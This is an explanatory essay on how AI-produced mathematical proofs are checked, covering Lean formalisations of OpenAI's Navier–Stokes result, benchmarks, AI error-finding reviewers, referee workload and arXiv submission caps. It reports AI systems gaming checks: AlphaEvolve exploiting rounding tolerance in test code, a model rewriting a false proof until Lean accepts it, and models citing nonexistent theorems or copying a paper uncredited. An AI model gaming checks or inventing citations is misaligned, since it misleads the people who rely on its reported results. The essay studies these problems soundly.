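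A careful reader would still have to check that `riemannZeta` is the right function. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. These two properties determine the function everywhere except at s = 1. The true zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires a value for every input, and Mathlib's is about −0.98. If that value were 0, the theorem would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

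This takes an expert minutes, compared with months for a 199-page argument. Most of the other results in OpenAI's release use less familiar concepts. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version

For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the question was instead whether the Lean version supports the written proof as well as the theorem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's repository of the formal proofs, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, identifies the two theorems as alternatives C and D in the institute's official description. C is the claim that in ordinary space there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which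 no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. D is a similar claim for a fluid in a periodic space, where whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other.

In early October 2026, news reports described an error in this proof. The original source, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), makes a narrower claim. The paper accepts that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. It argues that the Lean proof differs from the written one and so does not show that the written one is correct. It takes no position on whether the written proof is correct.

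They give a small example of how this can happen. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a false proof of this fact that used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the right factorisation. An AI system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it will repair or replace a faulty argument, because the test doesn't require the translation to follow the original.

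They document two differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in equation 8.19, part of Lemma 8.6. It concerns functions F on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges join up, and an operator N that measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction. N⁻¹ reverses N. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that G and its derivatives up to order r ever reach. The two versions are

- in the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
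- in Lean, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K depend on m but not on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of F.

The extra derivative comes from the method used in the Lean proof. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Reversing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by about |k|ᵐ. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the original wave is no larger than about (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾, so the result is at most about (1 + |k|)⁻³. The sum over all pairs is finite because the exponent is below −2. The Lean proof reuses a general result that needs an exponent of −4, so it requires m + 5 derivatives. The paper's version therefore looks right, and the Lean version works equally well because F has derivatives of every order.

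The other difference, in equation 10.19, goes deeper. This estimate helps to show that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The two versions bound the same quantity by

- in the paper, (C/R)[(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]
- in Lean, C[(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

Here B measures the difference between the two solutions in a region of size R, and A measures how sharply that difference varies. The last terms of the two bounds match, but only the Lean version contains A, and the paper's inequality relating A to B does not turn one bound into the other. The paper's proof cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operators and an inequality that uses one more derivative, which introduces A. The Lean version also covers every moment in time, while the paper's version covers "almost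 every" moment.

OpenAI's description of the repository is consistent with these findings. It states that the files formalise "the results presented in" the paper, but does not specify how the files prove them. In a news report for El-Balad.com, Reed (2026) writes that OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical, which is more than that description claims. The report quotes Hansen and Circelli but no reply from OpenAI. To trust the theorem, mathematicians need to read only its statement and the definitions in it, although the report concludes that they must read the machine-generated version line by line.

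The mismatch does matter to anyone who wants to use the paper. Mathematicians often apply a lemma from one paper in another, and Lean has not checked equation 8.19 with four derivatives. Anyone who needs that version has to check the paper's argument or settle for the weaker bound. The mismatch also matters to a referee who is tempted to skip the written proof because a Lean version exists. Circelli told Reed, "This formalisation process is trying to replace peer review."

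Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that doing so is harder than the halting problem (deciding for every program whether it ever stops). This result concerns all possible texts and doesn't prevent someone from comparing two versions of a particular lemma. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the relevant passages, it took just over three minutes to describe each of the differences above. They then had to confirm its answers by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming.

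A formal statement can also match the official wording but miss the question people had in mind. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the Clay prize only through "a controversial loophole". Alternatives C and D let the solver choose an outside force, while A and B, which claim that smooth solutions always last, set the force to zero. A proof of C therefore doesn't settle what happens to a fluid with no outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge dealt with that case in a separate proof in November. Comparator would not flag this, because the theorem is exactly the one the institute wrote down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) openly mentions the force and says the company does not intend to claim the prize.

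### Answers a program can check without a formal proof

Some problems need no formal proof because an ordinary program can test the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduces Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved problems of this kind. The pilot version had 14. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a very rare pattern of symmetries, called M₂₃. A program can quickly check whether a given polynomial's roots have that pattern.

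Other problems in the benchmark require a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can test them all. Epoch instead asks for an algorithm that produces the construction for any given number. The checking program runs the algorithm on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction or could feasibly find one by search. Success is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but it is not a proof, because the algorithm could fail on a number outside the test set.

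Epoch AI considered asking for Lean proofs and decided against it for three reasons. Lean lacked the foundations of many fields. Even where it could express a problem, it might lack the concepts needed for the solution. And it probably still had obscure bugs that models could exploit. AI models have since formalised results in many fields, so the first two reasons are now weaker. Testing answers by program also has a drawback, since it favours concrete problems over work that builds new theory.

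Epoch also warns that a checking program may accept an answer that falls short of what the mathematician had in mind. This has happened with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score best on a test. Terence Tao, who tried it on dozens of problems with three colleagues in 2025, reported that it was extremely good at finding flaws in their checking code. In one problem, they wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Their code allowed for rounding errors by treating two distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same spot, so the code counted their distances from any corner elsewhere as equal.

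A person who looked at the polygon would have seen the problem immediately, but a search that tries thousands of candidates reports only the best one's score. Tao's remedies were to use exact arithmetic or to assume the worst case whenever rounding left any doubt. He noted that designing a check that nobody can exploit takes considerable human effort. Lean's kernel works exactly, so rounding can't help a candidate pass. The polygon would fail in Lean unless the person who wrote the formal statement had copied the tolerance into it.

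### What formalising costs

Until recently, few mathematicians formalised their work because it took so long. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) quotes a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about 40 hours. Research papers are denser and take longer per page. Good organisation helped. In late 2023, Tao and more than twenty volunteers formalised a new combinatorics paper of about thirty pages in three weeks, which people thought was fast.

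OpenAI's agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it, or about six minutes for each of the paper's 166 pages. The 2005 rate was 40 hours per textbook page. Cook assumes that a research page takes 20 times as much work, so at that rate the paper would have taken 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours. He concludes that the time needed has fallen by four orders of magnitude.

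The comparison favours the machines because it sets 132,800 hours of labour against 17 hours of elapsed time, during which many copies of a model may have been working. The factor of 20 is also Cook's guess. An unsourced reader comment under his post puts the computing cost at one or two million dollars, or $6,000 to $12,000 a page. If that is right, the saving in money is closer to tenfold, and Cook's figure mainly describes the saving in time. Smaller results probably cost far less. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all ten results at roughly $2,000. A model then formalised every argument, although OpenAI gives no separate price for that step.

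Computers can now check proofs about as fast as they are announced. OpenAI had a verified Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes theorems two days before it published them, and an outsider had repeated the check of the quasi-Riemann proof within four days of its release. By contrast, the referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture spent five years on it without becoming certain it was correct.

Formal proofs can also settle claims that experts have left in doubt. In December 2025, Chow suggested a few contested proofs as test cases for Lean. In one of them, Per Enflo claimed to solve the invariant subspace problem by proving that every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a counterexample that one of its models had found, and a formal version passed proof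 checkers within three days. The counterexample shows that Enflo's paper contains a mistake without identifying where it is.

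## Proofs and papers checked by experts and by AI reviewers

Most new mathematics is still written in ordinary prose with no Lean file attached, so somebody has to read it to check it. For decades this has usually been a referee, but many authors now also ask an AI model to read their drafts.

### What a referee does with a proof

An editor usually starts by asking a few specialists whether a paper looks important. If they like it, a referee then checks whether it is right, which takes much longer. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, takes this description from Greiffenhagen's interviews with editors of leading journals, and adds that the check never guarantees the paper is right. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American.

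Referees seldom verify every line. They look for the few steps that everything else depends on, try them on simple cases, and look up the cited theorems to make sure their conditions hold. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, questions from a referee, Nick Katz, exposed a gap that took a year to repair. But few papers get that much attention. Fukui cites Melvyn Nathanson's opinion, published by the American Mathematical Society, that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. He concluded that people rarely check hard technical arguments in detail when they trust the author.

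A referee can assume that the routine parts of a human-written proof are sound, because a person who can write twelve fluent pages about a specialised topic usually understands it. A language model writes just as fluently when its argument fails, so the referee of an AI-written proof has to check the routine parts too, which takes more time.

Some reviewers decline to check a proof for errors. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer did not look for a mistake, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle one and that few number theorists would agree to look for it. The reviewer suggested writing the proof in Lean instead. Fukui spent months doing so with AI coding agents and found that the last step relied on a claim he had never proved.

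### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues tried to solve all 700 that the site then marked as open, using Aletheia, an AI agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia writes a solution in prose and then checks it with a second AI component. Mathematicians examined only the solutions that passed this check.

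| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI check | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and about the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The precision of the AI check was therefore 31.5% if any correct argument counts, 6.5% if the argument must answer the intended question, and 2.5% if it must also be new. Its miss rate is unknown because the team did not have enough experts to grade the other 488 responses. Even the 212 were too many for specialists to grade, so mathematicians from other fields first quickly narrowed them to 27, accepting some mistakes.

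Fifty of the 63 correct answers did not solve the intended problem. Usually Aletheia had given a technical term a different meaning from the one on Bloom's site. For example, "convolution" is a way of combining two sequences, and it has an additive and a Dirichlet version. The sixth term in the additive version is calculated from pairs of positions that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while the Dirichlet version uses pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. Other problems contained copying errors or omissions. In one case, Aletheia correctly solved a fairly hard problem that the site had copied accurately from a paper in which Erdős himself had misstated it.

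Misread problems can be rare overall but common among the solved ones, because a misread problem is often trivial. Suppose Aletheia attempted 700 problems, had the wrong version of one in ten, and solved 70% of those but 2% of the rest. It would then produce 49 correct answers to the wrong problem and about 13 to the right one, almost exactly the split that Feng and colleagues found.

A similar selection effect explains why eight of the remaining 13 already had solutions in the literature. On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a solution without finding one. The problems that AI solves first tend to be easy, and easy problems are the most likely to have a forgotten solution. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered one, apparently without its authors noticing. Another was a variant of a question from a 2012 test for China's olympiad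 team. Aletheia found the published solutions to five of the eight and seems to have rediscovered solutions to the other three, although it might have absorbed the ideas in training.

The team spent longer searching the literature and working out what each problem meant than checking the proofs. Lean would not have helped with either task. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but further searching and consultation with outside experts reduced the count to five. Feng and colleagues think other mathematicians probably found those five too but did not consider them worth publishing. None of the five would make a research paper on its own, though one led to a more general result that did.

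*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against quoting 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia only located and because nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

Newer models still misread problems. In October 2026, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* examined AI answers to randomly sampled conjectures and found some counterexamples too simple to be plausible. In one case, a model offered a pentagon as a counterexample to a conjecture about networks. Any specialist would have tried a pentagon first, so the model had probably tested a different statement from the one intended.

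Results are very different when the statements are fixed in advance and the problems are harder. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty, and required solutions in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

### First Proof's referees

The First Proof project avoids the literature problem by using questions that its contributing mathematicians have recently solved, with the solutions kept private until the test is over. In the first round in February 2026, the organisers released ten problems and let anyone work on them for a week. They did not grade the entries or check how much people had helped the AI systems. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the systems had together solved about eight of the problems, among thousands of pages of worthless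 text.

*First Proof Second Batch* describes the second round, which was much stricter. The organisers ran four systems themselves on ten new problems, with 24 hours and no human input. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a public model many times and have it check and revise its work. One harness failed to answer one problem because of errors on OpenAI's servers, which left 39 solutions.

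Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard in early June to grade the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. At least two specialists read each solution and gave it one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A solution with a mathematical gap could get "minor revisions" only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the gap and that nobody would need to check the fix. Bad writing alone could not push a correct, comprehensible solution below that grade. The editors then made one decision for each solution, and the top two grades counted as passing.

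| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. Momus's developers say that timeouts corrupted its run. The best solution, by ProofCouncil, concerned an equation with random noise. Its method differed from that of the mathematicians who set the problem, and it proved a slightly stronger intermediate result. All three referees called the solution essentially flawless.

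According to the referees' reports, the other solutions were slow to grade because many went through the easy parts in great detail and hurried over the hardest step, often with a citation. Asked to prove a statement in geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited essentially the same statement as a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. In its answer to the random-noise problem, the model cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a negligible set. The rest of the proof needed the stronger claim, and a non-expert could easily have missed the difference.

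One of ProofCouncil's solutions relied on a "fact" from the literature that turned out not to be there. The referees spent a long time trying to prove it and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They could not agree whether the solution needed major revisions or should be rejected, and the editors rejected it. Most other disagreements were milder, such as whether a correct but badly explained solution was flawless or needed minor revisions.

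Correct solutions could also be hard to grade. A referee called one of them "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical steps came in no clear order. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". Richard Schwartz set a problem about Möbius bands, and three systems solved it by adapting a recent paper of his. Two of the three never cited him, although both kept his labels and one followed parts of his paper line by line. The organisers say that a journal would treat this as plagiarism in a human submission.

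Thirty experts worked for two days, which comes to 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half for each solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced the solutions for about $12 each. The referees could compare each argument with one already known to work, which journal referees usually can't do.

A third round has since overtaken these scores. First Proof (2026) announced in October that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, had solved nine of ten new problems at a cost of $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, an academic harness, solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Solutions could now score below zero, to discourage wrong answers.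 Siege withheld five answers and got three of its other five right, while GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten.

Solutions became better and cheaper between June and October, but grading them still took thirty experts two days. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses averaged negative scores for writing. Inadequate citations and poor writing make even a correct proof slower to check.

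### AI models that look for errors

A model that can write a correct research proof may also be able to find mistakes in other people's proofs, and human review misses many. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated the main statements of 50 papers from one of the most selective mathematics journals into Lean. After people reviewed the translations, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra looked for remaining problems. The models found translation mistakes for 11 of the papers. For seven others, the published theorem was false as written because it omitted an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and specialists would probably have supplied them without thinking.

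In October 2026, the MathArena project used GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to extract the main theorems from newer papers on the preprint server arXiv and look for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then checked and graded for severity. Tim Gehrunger, a co-author who also leads the ProofCouncil team, describes the work in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026).

| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
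|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: clear intention, but a gap in the literal wording | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last figure represents only two papers, so the true rate for August and September could be from about 0.2% to 5%. But the share of papers with any counterexample fell from 64% to 39%, a drop too large to be chance.

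Gehrunger thinks the fall probably happened because authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, as many colleagues have told him they do. But over a quarter of arXiv papers in those two months acknowledged using AI, and he adds that errors may be harder for a model to find in arguments that AI helped to write. In that case, part of the fall would be due to GPT-6.1 Sol missing more errors, not to papers containing fewer.

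Even if authors' own checks explain the whole fall in reported errors, the fall overstates how much the papers improved. Suppose 10% of papers originally had a major error and the model could find 60% of those, so it reported errors in 6% of papers. If three quarters of authors run the same model first and fix what it finds, the reported rate drops to 1.5%. Another 4% of papers still have errors the model can't detect, so the true rate is 5.5%. The reported rate has fallen by three quarters, but the true rate has fallen by less than half. Researchers could test which explanation is right by inserting known errors into human-written and AI-written papers and comparing how many the model misses in each group.

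The study is also limited to main results, as *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes, so a false lemma counts only if it makes a main theorem false. A search for counterexamples can't detect a bad proof of a true theorem, the kind of error referees spend much of their time looking for.

### How often AI reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can miss a real error or report one that doesn't exist. Misses are easier to measure, because researchers can start with papers whose errors they know. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI models this way on studies that evaluate government policies. By February 2026 the best models found about 83% of the errors, up from an estimated 30% or so for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

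The 99% comes from tests with a single error in each paper, and real papers may have several or none. It also doesn't measure false alarms, since a reviewer that objected to every sentence would find every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision only for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no false-alarm rate to match the record miss rate.

To measure false alarms, an expert has to investigate each reported mistake. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, did this for a few dozen published papers in his own field. The AI reported mistakes in five papers, including one of his own, and all five reports were correct. With so few reports, the true share that are correct could still be as low as about 48%. We also can't tell from this test what the AI missed in the other papers.

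Both rates depend on what counts as an error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies for testing AI checkers, one for olympiad problems and one for First Proof solutions. They differ on a solution that states a difficult lemma and explains how it fits into the argument but doesn't prove it. The olympiad policy treats this as a substantial gap, while the First Proof policy treats it as minor unless someone has shown that the approach fails. An AI reviewer that rejects the solution is therefore right under the olympiad policy but raises a false alarm under the First Proof policy.

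An author who runs an AI check before posting a paper can tolerate some false alarms, because they know the argument well and can dismiss a bad objection quickly. False alarms do much more harm when a stranger publishes them. In the author's own check, the greater danger is an error that both the model that helped write the paper and the model that reviewed it tend to miss, as the earlier calculation about correlated judges shows.

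### Criticism that is cheap to produce

In October 2026 an anonymous author posted *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, an AI audit of two Berkeley economists known for their work on inequality and taxing the rich. It covers 138 papers and lists 2,035 problems, and rates 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper separately, recalculating results from the authors' data where they could. A third AI agent then tried to refute each objection and discarded the ones it refuted. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) quoted the totals on his widely read blog on 28 October, a few days before the US midterm elections.

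One objection concerns a study of how Danish pensioners respond to a savings limit above which they lose a yearly cash payment. The study attributes the whole response to that payment. According to the audit, the same limit also governs a health subsidy, so nobody knows how much of the response the payment caused. The objection is reasonable, but answering it requires looking up how the Danish rules changed and perhaps analysing the data again. The audit lists 13 other problems with that paper. If the authors needed two hours for each of the 2,035 problems, answering them all would take about two years of full-time work.

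The audit's most damaging finding is that 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction exaggerate the papers' claims. The research may be biased, but the audit procedure also favoured objections that weaken the papers, because the auditors examined every assumption on which the conclusions depended and the third agent graded problems by how far they undermined each paper's main claim. Running the same audit on papers by economists who reached opposite conclusions would help separate the two explanations.

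The audit is also hard to check because, as Kelkar (2026) notes in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, its author shared no code or data. Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job and replied that other researchers had scrutinised his work for years using public code and data. Neither that scrutiny nor the anonymous list of 147 serious objections shows whether the objections are correct. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is hopeful about AI replication in general, argued that the audit could be ignored simply because its own work wasn't replicable. Kelkar expects AI review to help when authors and critics cooperate, and otherwise to produce an endless exchange of papers and rebuttals.

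Open methods make criticism easier to answer but don't reduce the amount of it. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, released the code for a system that reruns the calculations behind published articles. It reported discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of 4,452 articles from five economics journals. A discrepancy may not change an article's conclusion, but someone has to check. Checking all 3,460 articles would take one economist almost 14 years at one working day per article.

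## How communities decide which unproven claims to examine

No economist is likely to spend 14 years working through one program's list of discrepancies, so somebody has to choose which ones to look at. *Triage* means deciding which claims to check, and in what order, when people can't check them all. People can get this wrong by spending effort on a worthless claim or by ignoring a sound one.

People notice the time they waste on a bad claim, but a sound claim that everyone ignores looks worthless until someone else proves it again. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a private scholar in Berlin, published a solution to a problem of Gauss's about number systems built from the square root of a negative number. In nine of these systems, every number factors into primes in only one way, and Heegner proved that there is no tenth. Other mathematicians did not accept his proof, mainly because he had quoted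 a part of Heinrich Weber's work that they knew to be wrong, although the proof never used it. Heegner died in 1965, two years before Harold Stark published a proof that number theorists accepted. Those who then reread Heegner's paper found that it had been essentially right.

A rough rule for balancing the risk of missing a correct claim against the risk of wasting time on a wrong one is that a claim is worth checking if its chance of being right, multiplied by the value of finding that out, is greater than the time needed to check it. If a sound proof is worth 1,000 hours of a mathematician's time and a check takes 20 hours, a claimed proof with more than a 2% chance of being sound is worth checking. That chance is hard to estimate without doing the check.

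### The Wolfskehl Prize

In 1908 the Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen announced a prize of 100,000 marks, left by Paul Wolfskehl, for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. To keep the work manageable, the society would consider only proofs published in a periodical or sold in bookshops, and it would wait at least two years after publication before paying, so that other mathematicians had time to object. It still received 621 solutions in the first year.

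Edmund Landau, who headed Göttingen's mathematics department from 1909 to 1934, had to deal with dozens of claimed proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem a month. According to Simon Singh's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, he printed hundreds of reply cards with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and gave one to a student along with each new manuscript. This saved time because the student could stop at the first mistake, and had to check every line only if there were none. It also moved the work from a professor to students, whose time was less valuable.

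By 1974 the academy had about three metres of letters on Fermat's Last Theorem. A secretary sent back complete nonsense at once and passed anything that looked like mathematics to an assistant, F. Schlichting, who was still getting three or four letters a month. He wrote that nearly all of them used little more than school mathematics but could still be very complicated to understand. Andrew Wiles, an established number theorist, finished his proof in 1995 and collected the Wolfskehl Prize two years later. Singh reports in *The Wolfskehl Prize* that one or two letters a week still arrived after that, from people looking for the simpler proof that Fermat might have had.

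In hindsight, the academy could have discarded every letter from a stranger without missing a proof. The same policy at a journal would have excluded Heegner's paper, which did contain a proof.

### Ten signs of a wrong proof

In January 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson faced the same question as Landau when several people asked his opinion of a preprint. It claimed a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Aaronson had not read it, because reading all such papers would have left him no time for anything else. Three of his blog's readers said that it looked good, but it contained an error and the author withdrew the claim. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, Aaronson then listed what he looks for when he has ten minutes to decide whether a paper is worth reading. The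 first year's 621 Fermat manuscripts would have taken about 104 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 12,420 hours at 20 hours each.

The right-hand column of the table is an assessment of how well each sign works when a language model has written the paper.

| Aaronson's sign | When a model has written the text |
|---|---|
| 1. The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics | Useless, since models write TeX easily |
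| 2. They don't understand the question | Still informative, but a misreading is harder to spot |
| 3. The method would also prove something much stronger, perhaps something false | Still informative |
| 4. The result conflicts with a known impossibility theorem that the authors never mention | Still informative, though a model may mention the theorem and explain it away |
| 5. Confident claims turn vague by the end | Weak, since a model can sound equally confident throughout |
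| 6. The paper goes straight into technicalities without a new idea | Weaker, since a fluent introduction can make routine steps sound new |
| 7. It doesn't build on earlier work | Weak, since models cite freely |
| 8. It spends pages on standard material | Misleading, since correct AI proofs often do this too |
| 9. It dwells on practical or philosophical importance | Useless, since one instruction removes it |
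| 10. The techniques seem too weak for the problem | Still informative, but the hardest to apply |

Most of the signs that fail are ones a reader could apply without knowing the subject. Aaronson estimated, half jokingly, that checking whether a paper was written in TeX was enough to catch at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. The signs that still work require expertise. Someone applying the third sign, for example, might notice that a claimed proof that one kind of logic puzzle always takes exponential time would work equally well for a simpler kind that computers solve quickly. Aaronson once spent four months proving an impossibility result that later let him reject a paper or two without reading them.

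Experts also disagree about the harder signs. One commenter thought a famous 2002 paper, which gave a fast and certain test for prime numbers, failed signs 6, 7 and 10. Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea in it straight away. The paper was correct. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was also correct, though sign 6 would have counted against it because it was a single formula with no explanation. It was so quick to check that it needed no triage.

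When a newspaper reported on a 2011 preprint claiming to prove the Collatz conjecture, *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* recommended Aaronson's list and similar ones as a first screen. Another of his commenters suggested waiting a week or two to see whether a claim survives. This is good advice for an individual reader, but it works only if somebody else reads the paper in the meantime.

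### Writing as a filter

Until recently, most bad ideas never reached a reader because writing them up took too long. In the earlier example, a sound proof was worth 1,000 hours. Suppose it is worth the same to its author. If the paper takes 200 hours to write, it is worth writing only if the author thinks it has at least a 20% chance of being right. Almost every paper is then worth reading for someone who needs a 2% chance, even if authors are several times too optimistic. If a model cuts the writing to two hours, the author's threshold falls to 0.2%, and many papers that fall below the reader's 2% threshold become worth writing.

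This filter worked on most people, but the Fermat letters show that it never worked on those who were sure they were right. Lemire (2026), in *Writing a paper is no longer a signal*, says that a highly productive professor might once have written five solid manuscripts a year, whereas he could now have his AI agents produce one every other day. Lemire edits an established journal, and his chart of weekly submissions, published at the end of November, shows low numbers through the spring and then a sharp rise, with a peak of 112 manuscripts in one week. He doesn't say how many of them used AI or how many were any good, and one journal may not be typical.

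Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues published much broader evidence in *Science* in December 2025. They analysed about two million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, on the biology server bioRxiv and on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences. They compared abstracts written before 2023 with versions produced by a language model to learn what machine-assisted text looks like, then identified when individual authors seemed to have started using one. These authors went on to post about a third more papers on arXiv than similar authors who had not, and over 50% more on the other two servers.

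They also tested whether complex prose was still a sign of good work, using later publication in a journal or conference as the measure of quality. More complex language went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Researchers may have started using AI because they already had more to write, so the tools may not account for all of the rise in output. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality. The data end in mid-2024, when models could polish a paper but rarely produce its results, so complex prose has probably become an even weaker sign of quality since then.

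Losing polished writing as a sign of quality has had one good effect. Reviewers had been mistaking fluency in English for part of a paper's quality, and the largest gains in output went to researchers at Asian institutions, many of whom had been writing in a second language.

Higher output would be welcome if readers could find the good papers. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Hahnel (2026) imagines 1,000 papers with 100 useful contributions growing to 100,000 papers with 1,000. That is ten times as much useful work, but if people can still read only 1,000 papers and can't tell which are good, they will find about ten useful contributions instead of 100. Hahnel recognises this problem and describes posting a theory without being able to check it as a request for work, because somebody else has to find out whether it is coherent, new and consistent with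 what is known.

### Submission limits and bans

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the latest month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv's volunteer moderators do not referee papers, but they do decide whether each one is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards. From 1 October 2026, each submitter may send two new papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice should be.

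The cap of two papers a month allows 24 a year, almost five times what Lemire considers highly productive. It therefore restricts only very prolific submitters, and doesn't stop large numbers of people from each sending one weak paper. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having their members take turns submitting. Judging how well the cap works will require data on submissions per person, since the total could keep growing even if every submitter obeys the rule.

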